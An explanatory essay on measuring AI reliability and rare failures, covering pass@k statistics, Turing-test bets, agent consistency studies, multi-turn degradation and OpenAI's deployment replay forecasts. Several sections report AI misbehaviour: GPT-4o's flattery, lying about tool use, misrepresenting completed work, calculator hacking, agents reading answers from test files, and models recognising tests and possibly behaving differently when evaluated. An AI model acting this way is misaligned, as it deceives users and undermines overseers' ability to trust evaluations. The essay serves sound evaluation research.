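To estimate a failure rate, we have to count every run, but people often hear about only one. A company that films its AI assistant booking a holiday can record ten attempts and publish the one that went well. If the assistant succeeds 30% of the time, the company has a 97% chance of getting at least one good recording. The recording is genuine and shows that the assistant can book a holiday, but a customer who tries it once will probably see it fail.

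### At least once or every time

Two measures keep these claims apart. For *k* runs of the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

For a single run, both are equal to *p*. With more runs they separate quickly.

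| Success rate in one run | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who knows only pass@10 can hardly tell a system that fails half the time from one that fails once in a hundred runs.

Which measure matters depends on the job. A novelist who wants a title for her book can ask for ten and will be happy if she likes one. An employee needs all twelve of her monthly payslips to be correct each year. If a payroll system gets 99% of payslips right, the employee has only an 89% chance of a year without a mistake.

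In practice nobody knows *p*. A tester who has run a task *n* times, with *c* successes, can estimate both measures by working out what would happen if she drew *k* of those runs at random. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the estimates are:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an assistant succeeds in three out of five runs of a task. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain two successes and one contains two failures, so the estimate is 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2. The tester averages each estimate over all the tasks in a test.

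### How many trials must the machine pass?

Kurzweil's wager does not specify whether the machine has to pass one of a session's three trials or all of them. The machine's chance of passing the session is its pass@3 if one is enough, and its pass^3 if it needs all three.

Suppose a machine has a 30% chance of convincing any one judge that it is human, which is the rate in Turing's forecast. It convinces exactly two of three judges with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%, and all three with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so it convinces the required two or more in 21.6% of trials. The table gives the results for this machine and some better ones. The calculations omit the ranking criterion and assume that judges and trials are independent.

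| Chance of convincing one judge | Passes one trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes at least two of three | Passes all three | Passes at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 52% | 12% | 1% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | 88% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With the same machine and judges, Kurzweil's chance of winning in one session could be 52% or 1%, depending on a detail the committee has not yet settled.

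The last column is there because the bet allows more than one session. Under the rules that Kurzweil published, he, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before the final one in 2029. The Foundation may hold more than two early sessions but doesn't have to. Two early sessions and the final one, with three trials each, make nine trials. The rules are clear that one pass before the deadline is enough and that failures in earlier sessions don't count against Kurzweil. Money is the main limit on repeated attempts, since a committee member who calls an early session has to fund it or raise the funds.

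Over three sessions, the 30% machine would have an 89% chance of winning the bet if one good trial is enough. If it has to pass all three trials in the same session, its chance is 3%.

These figures are somewhat extreme because real trials wouldn't be fully independent. The machine will tend to fail or pass several trials together, depending on whether it has a weakness that many judges know how to find. If every trial had the same result, the machine's chance of passing would be 21.6% regardless of how many trials there were or how the committee combined them.

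Requiring a pass in every trial would be very strict because of the ranking criterion, under which the computer must do at least as well as two of the three human foils. If judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, they would rank them at random, and the computer would meet this criterion only somewhat more than half the time. A perfect imitation of a person would therefore probably fail at least one of three trials. But if one good trial were enough, a machine that most judges recognize would have about an even chance of passing in each session. The committee would do better to pool the judges' verdicts from all the trials and compare the machine's overall record with that of the foils.

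### Choosing the contestant

People can also try several configurations and enter whichever does best. The wager's rules allow this, since whoever calls a session chooses the computer. Kurzweil could rehearse with dozens of configurations before calling a session.

Jones and Bergen openly report such a choice in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They first ran an exploratory study with five prompts and seven models, then entered the two models and the persona that had done best. They chose the persona using visitors to their public website as judges. The winning prompt describes a 19-year-old who doesn't try very hard to seem human, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly gives answers of fewer than five words, which give a judge little to examine.

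In the main experiment, the persona raised both models' win rates with both groups of judges:

| Model and judges | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Prolific workers | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates | 69% | 28% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, Prolific workers | 65% | 47% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, undergraduates | 45% | 26% |

Jones and Bergen consider whether the credit should go to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". They point out that ELIZA's results were also due to its programmers, and that a developer could train a model to behave like the 19-year-old without any prompt. They add that language models are flexible partly because people can steer them easily.

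This is a good answer to the question of whether a machine can pass, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what will happen when she opens a chatbot and types the first thing that comes to mind. She hasn't compared five prompts, so her results may be closer to those in the right-hand column.

### The winner's curse

Picking the best of many candidates also causes a statistical problem, because the candidate with the best score has usually been lucky as well as good.

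If 35 candidates, one for each combination of five prompts and seven models, each had a 50% chance of fooling the judge in every game, their scores over 25 games would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. (This isn't a reconstruction of Jones and Bergen's study, since they don't report trying every combination.) The best of 35 such scores is typically about two standard deviations above the average, or about 71% here. A researcher who reported only that score would seem to have found a machine that judges choose as human more often than real people, even though all 35 candidates are equally good.

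Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Playing more games weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If each candidate played 250 games, the best score would still average about 57%. The effect is also weaker when the candidates really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit, though its winning score will usually still be a little too high.

The solution is to test the winner again and ignore its earlier score. Jones and Bergen did this by registering their hypotheses before the main experiment, running new games with undergraduates, and then repeating the experiment with Prolific workers. Luck in the exploratory study couldn't carry over to these games. If GPT-4.5 with its persona had a true win rate of 50%, its chance of winning as many games as it did would have been far below one in a billion. Its 73% win rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often that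 configuration wins against judges like these.

But a fresh test of the chosen configuration doesn't show how a typical one performs. If a school times 35 pupils over 100 metres and then times the fastest again, the second time is a fair measure of her speed but shows almost nothing about the other 34. To find out how fast a typical pupil runs, the school would have to time some picked at random. Similarly, a firm that wants to know how well its staff will do with a chatbot should test the prompts its staff write, and give the most weight to the kinds they write most often.

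Sometimes the best configuration is the one that matters. A bank can spend months on the prompt for its help assistant and then give every customer the final version, so they never see the ones it rejected. A fresh test of the final version, on requests like theirs, then gives the bank the evidence it needs. A demonstration is much less useful to a buyer if the vendor refined the prompt for it but leaves her to write her own.

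### Two assistants with the same average

Even a single fixed configuration doesn't do equally well every time. How much its runs vary is something an average score can hide completely.

Suppose two assistants take a test of 100 tasks and both average 80%. The steady assistant always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The erratic assistant has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
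|---|---|---|
| Average success in one run | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

A tester who runs each task once can't tell the two assistants apart, but they would be very different to work with. If the steady assistant prepares a firm's payslips and always gets them wrong for people who changed jobs mid-month, somebody will notice the pattern, and the firm can give those payslips to a clerk. The erratic assistant could get any payslip wrong in any month, and an employee has a 7% chance of twelve correct ones in a year. However, when somebody notices a mistake, the erratic assistant will probably get it right on a second try, whereas the steady assistant will fail again.

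Real systems are usually somewhere between the two. If a system's average success rate over all tasks is *m*, its pass^k is at least *m*^*k*, the erratic assistant's result, and at most *m*, the steady assistant's. The lower limit holds because the average of several success rates' *k*th powers is never less than the *k*th power of their average. So if the average is 80%, we know only that pass^8 is between 17% and 80%. Narrowing that range requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

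### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks to test the models as agents, which can act through tools such as a web browser or a booking database. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer who wants, for example, a refund or a changed booking. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

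Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely word. Runs still differ slightly because computers round numbers differently depending on how many other requests they are handling.

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

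- Consistency is how similar the repeated runs are in their results, in the steps the agent takes, and in the time and money it uses.
- Robustness is how much of the agent's accuracy survives when the researchers reword the instructions, make its tools fail 20% of the time, or change details such as date formats.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence in its own work matches the results.
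- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately so that an average can't hide rare but serious violations.

For consistency of results, they start from the variance of a task's outcomes. If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs, the variance is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is never more than 0.25. They divide by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to:

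outcome consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

The first version of the paper used a different formula, which contained a mistake that four readers pointed out. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the researchers had used an estimate of variance meant for inferring an unknown population from a small sample. This gave every task with mixed outcomes a negative score, which their software rounded up to zero.

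| Successes in five runs | Score under the old formula | Score under the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

An agent that failed once in five runs had therefore looked as inconsistent as one whose results were nearly random. The corrected formula is fairer, but with five runs it slightly overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, though its true consistency is zero, because some tasks would have the same result four or five times by chance.

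The correction didn't change the main conclusion that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over 24 months of new models. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. All 15 models had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k.

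Some of the detailed findings are more surprising. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Newer agents were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which tasks they had got wrong.

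### How much has reliability lagged?

An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time, as well as by succeeding every time. Among the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker, the most accurate solved 80% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.85, while the least accurate solved 17% and scored 0.80. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, solved about half of its tasks. Agents with middling accuracy have the most room to vary, so a model may become less consistent as it improves from very poor to mediocre.

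The overall score has a similar problem. A third of it is robustness, where all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99 and so had little room to improve. Predictability varied far more, from 0.43 to 0.84. "Reliability has barely improved" is therefore a rough summary of several trends, and the lack of progress is clearest for consistency.

Whether a consistency score is acceptable depends on how the agent is used. An agent would score 0.85 if 77 tasks in 100 had the same result in all five runs and each of the other 23 had one run that differed from the other four. That score would be fine for a research assistant whose work somebody reads. If the agent handled refunds without supervision, a customer with one of those 23 requests could get a different decision by asking on another day.

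Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but note that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. By their formula, with many runs per task, an agent that is right 80% of the time could have an outcome consistency anywhere between 0.36 and 1, while one that is right 99% of the time would have at least 0.96. The objection is therefore nearly correct for tasks on which models almost never fail, but for harder tasks we can infer little about consistency from average accuracy.

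They also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks for a birthday poem twice probably hopes for two different poems.

The experiment has other limits. Its two benchmarks, one with only 26 usable tasks, cover a small part of what agents do. The experiment used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, per benchmark, and a different scaffold might have produced different results. The agents might also have been less consistent at a higher temperature, which some tasks may need.

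The scaffold for GAIA needed several repairs before the final version. Some agents could read the correct answer in a file on the test computer or look it up on a public website, so the researchers blocked both routes. They also found that agents had failed every task with a certain type of spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. An agent that always fails such tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them, so a broken tool can make an agent seem more consistent than it is.

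### Requests that arrive in pieces

GAIA gives an agent the whole task at the start. In conversation, people often explain what they want bit by bit, which can make a model's results vary much more.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering programming, database queries, arithmetic and three other kinds of task, and split each into pieces. In one, the user asks how long a boy called Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the target and the rates of making and melting in later messages.

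Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each form, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces.

The wording of the pieces explains little of this. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. The number of pieces didn't matter much either. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already had trouble when the instruction came in two parts.

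To separate ability from variation, Laban and colleagues looked at the ten scores for each instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, which is roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by only 16% but increased unreliability by 112%. The average gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was about 50 points out of 100.

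Answers to four of the six kinds of task are scored as either right or wrong, so the gap for a single instruction tends to be close to either 0 or 100. An average gap of 50 on these tasks would mean that for roughly half of the instructions, the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. When the models got the whole instruction at once, the more capable ones were more consistent. In the split conversations, all the models had similarly large gaps.

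Laban and colleagues attribute the problem largely to models answering too early. Told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, a model may reply that he needs three hours. If the user then adds that some snowballs melt, the correct answer becomes five hours. A person would start again, but the models tended to adjust their earlier answers. The two models in the experiment that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

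The scoring also favored the split conversations. A model could answer after every message, and only its best answer counted (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version). It had up to five attempts in a conversation of five messages, but only one when it was given the complete instruction. This is similar to reporting pass@5 for the split conversations and pass@1 for the complete instructions, yet the split conversations still had much lower scores.

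Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes chance from its choice of words, cut the gap between good and bad runs from 18 points to 3 when the model received complete instructions. When the instructions were split across a conversation, the gap only fell from 41 points to 32, likely because small differences in an early reply change what the user says next, and the conversations then become increasingly different.

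Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions and 59% when the instructions were split across messages. Its score rose to 65% when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in each new message, and to 77% when the user restated everything once at the end. Restating everything at the end is often impractical, though, because a real user often doesn't know which message will be the last.

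The simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied all the necessary information if the conversation went on long enough, so Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. That is plausible, but real users can also notice a mistake and complain, which the simulated user was not instructed to do.

The imitation game gives a judge little chance to notice any of this. Small talk about a candidate's day rarely depends on a detail from four messages earlier, and no answer has to take every message into account. A judge with two hours could spread a problem over several messages, but she would have to repeat this several times to see how much the results vary.

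### Later models

Newer models have done a little better than those Laban and colleagues first tested. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. The biggest improvement was in programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether the gap between good and bad runs has also narrowed.

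Models do worse when users change their requests than when users only add details. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users revised their requests during the conversation, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with accuracy on the same problem given in a single message. On some programming tasks, agents including GPT-5.1 used all 100 permitted tool calls without finishing.

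*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before they answer, provides the strongest qualification. Most of these systems also became less accurate and less reliable when a question arrived in pieces. But some had already lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the question as conversational clues, so the wording caused part of their decline. At least one model kept nearly all its single-message performance.

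Developers may also be able to reduce the effect. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites studies that did so by training models differently or changing how models handle earlier messages, for example by clearing the conversation when it goes wrong. Users can do something similar. The Decoder reports that the researchers advise asking the model to summarize all the requests so far, then pasting the summary into a new chat.

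## How do rare failures show up across millions of users?

In a service with millions of users, a fault that hardly any single user will ever encounter may still occur somewhere every minute. A user who sees a conversation going wrong can start a new chat, but that doesn't solve the problem for the company that runs the service.

### A small rate times a large number

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It will produce one harmful answer a day on average, and none on about 37% of days. ChatGPT receives far more queries, about two billion a day, according to a press report of OpenAI's own figures that Angell and colleagues cite.

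| Failure rate | Expected failures in a test of 10,000 prompts | Expected failures in two billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 200 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 2 |

A tail failure is too rare to expect in a test of ordinary size, but we should expect it in deployment. Every row of the table except the first describes a tail failure. Even 3,000 runs without a failure support only an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, which could still mean two million failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

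These counts can seem more alarming than they should. People would make millions of mistakes too if they answered two billion questions a day, and most mistakes in a chat, such as a wrong release date for a film, do the user little harm. A wrong dose of a medicine might do serious harm, so a developer needs to measure the rate of each kind of failure separately. The most serious kinds need to be the rarest, which makes their rates the hardest to measure.

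### A million copies of one adviser

The expected count also leaves out an important difference between an AI system and a large workforce. Suppose a million people ask the same question about a tax rule, and each asks a different, separately hired adviser. If every adviser has a 1% chance of having misunderstood the rule, about 10,000 people will get a wrong answer, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300.

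Now suppose they all ask copies of one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model learned the rule wrongly in training. The expected number of wrong answers is still 10,000. But there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that everybody does.

Copies of a model share faults because they run on the same parameters, but they don't always fail together. A model picks its words partly at random and people phrase their questions differently, so some users may get the right answer from a model that usually gets it wrong. Human advisers aren't fully independent either, because many took the same courses and read the same textbooks.

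Sharing faults has some advantages. Testing one copy of a model tests them all, whereas a million human advisers would each have to be tested, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy at once. However, a second opinion is much less useful, because another copy will probably repeat the mistake, while a second human adviser would probably have understood the rule.

A new fault also reaches everyone at once.

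### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update. By the company's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI thought one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

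The flattery was common enough for ordinary users to notice within days, so it wasn't a rare failure. Running the same tests more times wouldn't have exposed it, because nobody was measuring it. The results of the trial with users may even have made it look like an improvement.

But a mild and common fault can be serious for a few people, and a large service has many users of every kind. OpenAI said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If just one in 10,000 of its weekly users was close to a dangerous decision, 50,000 such people would have been using the same flattering model.

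The update shows that a fault can get past a developer's checks when nobody has a test for it. A fault can also get through when the developer has the right test but runs it too few times. Researchers have recently worked on both problems.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave in a much larger deployment. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their method gets more information from each query than whether the model passed or failed.

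Rare failures occur because a given query can have a small probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If a model answers the same query 10,000 times and misbehaves twice, the estimated probability is 1 in 5,000. A tester who asked once would almost certainly have recorded a pass. Many queries that look safe have a small probability of failure, which varies greatly from query to query.

Jones and colleagues then rank the queries by this probability and look at the extreme quantiles, because the most dangerous queries matter most. Only one query in a hundred has a probability above the top 1-in-100 quantile, so that quantile is roughly the highest probability to expect among a hundred queries. For a deployment of a million queries, we would want the top 1-in-a-million quantile, but a test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include one that extreme.

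To estimate it, they extend a straight line. They convert each query's probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If 1/*n* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, then for large *n*:

log(1/*n*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then read off the score for the *n* they want and convert it back into a probability.

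Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1-in-100 quantile is a probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the top 1-in-1,000 quantile is one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks again by a third of its current size each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Probability of misbehaviour for the worst query | Source |
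|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no misbehaviour. Yet in a deployment of a million queries, somebody is likely to send one that causes misbehaviour about one time in fifteen. Since every copy of the model responds to that query in the same way, anyone who learns of it can reuse it.

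The same quantiles give the chance that at least one user sees the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. With 1,000 queries that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by generating far more queries than they had used to fit the line. In their main experiment, the unwanted behaviour was giving out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of this behaviour on the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

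Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time.

However, some of the errors must have been very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

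As a stand-in for the real behaviour, most of these experiments also used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated the answers and counted any that contained the key piece of information. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also forecast how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown, again with fairly small errors.

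The longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic is a two-millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their method could work at that scale, since the line needs to be only somewhat longer on a logarithmic scale. But the longer the line, the more a small error in its slope throws off the forecast. If the exponent in the example shrank by a quarter instead of a third at each step, the forecast for a million queries would be 2% instead of 6.5%. A line fitted to ten points can easily be off by that much.

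The forecasts also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the queries change, though they point out that people who want to misuse a model will adapt to it.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test queries realistic is to take them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a user's conversation with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader model checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour on a list, and the share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the new model is released,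 the researchers apply the same grader to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Its list had 20 categories, some for forbidden content, such as harassment, and others for dishonesty, such as lying about the use of a tool.

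OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with the rates that OpenAI later observed, across 60 pairs of a category and a release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Only a third were forecasts in the usual sense, because two of the three releases were already over when the researchers analysed them. For the third release, GPT-5.4, the researchers filed predictions before the release and revised them afterwards, when they had improved the method but hadn't yet looked at the results.

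A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. In the figures Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the observed rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the old rates from GPT-5.2, the model before it. On this measure, predicting no change would have worked almost as well as the forecasts.

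Williams and colleagues tested this comparison formally, using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual counts. Before seeing the results, they predicted that replaying conversations would beat reusing the previous rate. Replaying scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, and the test did not support their prediction (*p* = 0.66).

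| Faults per 100,000 replies | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most accurate forecast here was for lying about tools. The rate tripled, almost exactly as the replayed conversations had predicted. The method also predicted a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, but that rate rose.

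Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since developers most need to know about those. In these categories, replaying had a smaller error than the previous rate 8 times out of 11. That is some evidence for the method, but the categories were selected because their rates changed, so a forecast of no change had to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. Nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

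A fairer comparison is with the difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses before releases, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. For large changes in forbidden content, replaying a sample of ordinary conversations predicted the right direction 12 times out of 13, while the difficult prompts did so 7 times out of 13.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had looked something up. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At the observed rate, 100 million replies would include 35,200 cases rather than the forecast 1,700.

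The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real service. When they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, the forecast should have matched the observed rate, but it didn't. They calculate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which they have since replaced.

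Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can find a fault nobody has thought of. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1 and reached users. Williams and colleagues later found it by running an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on replayed conversations from before that release. This is only one case, and the fault was fairly common. A similar search might have caught GPT-4o's flattery if whoever set it up had counted flattery as misbehaviour.

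For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the search detects every fault that appears at least ten times, as the researchers assume, this rules out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000. A fault just below that limit could still occur about 57,000 times in two billion replies. OpenAI says it can't use replays to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

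Failure rates also change after a release. The rate for a typical category varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI kept adjusting the instructions that ChatGPT receives. A forecast that was accurate for the first week could therefore be wrong by the third month.

In each replay, the new model writes only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model, and nobody sees how the user would have reacted to the new reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns.

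Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and because giving an untested model access to the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using records of past responses and a copy of the code the agent had been working on. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time when the simulation used the records and code, compared with 11.6% without them.

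Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can make similar forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

If a model can detect that it is being tested, its failure rate in even a large test may be a poor guide to its failure rate in deployment. Similarly, a driver who brakes whenever she sees a speed camera can have a clean record and still drive too fast elsewhere.

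Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. Some of the tests were of programming and mathematics, and others were of whether a model would cheat or deceive.

| Source of the transcript | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
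| Real conversations | 5.4% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot because they looked like exams or asked for a file named something like "solution.py". When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, even if it didn't consider this while working. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before answering. In 27% of tests for scheming, it stated that somebody was evaluating its conduct. The rate was 1.2% in tests for cheating, 0.018% in real conversations, and even lower in replayed ones. The researchers found no such statements in the programming and mathematics tests, although GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of those as tests when asked.

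None of this proves that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the researchers' monitor flagged such thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in the replays. The problem is smallest when a test measures what a model can do, because the aim is to get its best performance. The imitation game is such a test, and the San Diego prompts told the model about the game. For a developer who wants to know whether a model will lie to a customer, a test that looks like a real customer conversation is much more useful than an announced one.

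### Estimating rarer failures

Several research groups have tried to measure failures that are too rare to count directly. Most borrow methods from physics and engineering, where people need to estimate how often bridges will collapse without waiting for collapses to happen.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an altered version of a model that gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. For *k* answers, the estimate is:

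estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all harmful answers *x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing the answer and *q*(*x*) is the altered model's. In their experiments with small open models, this method gave about the same results as direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000.

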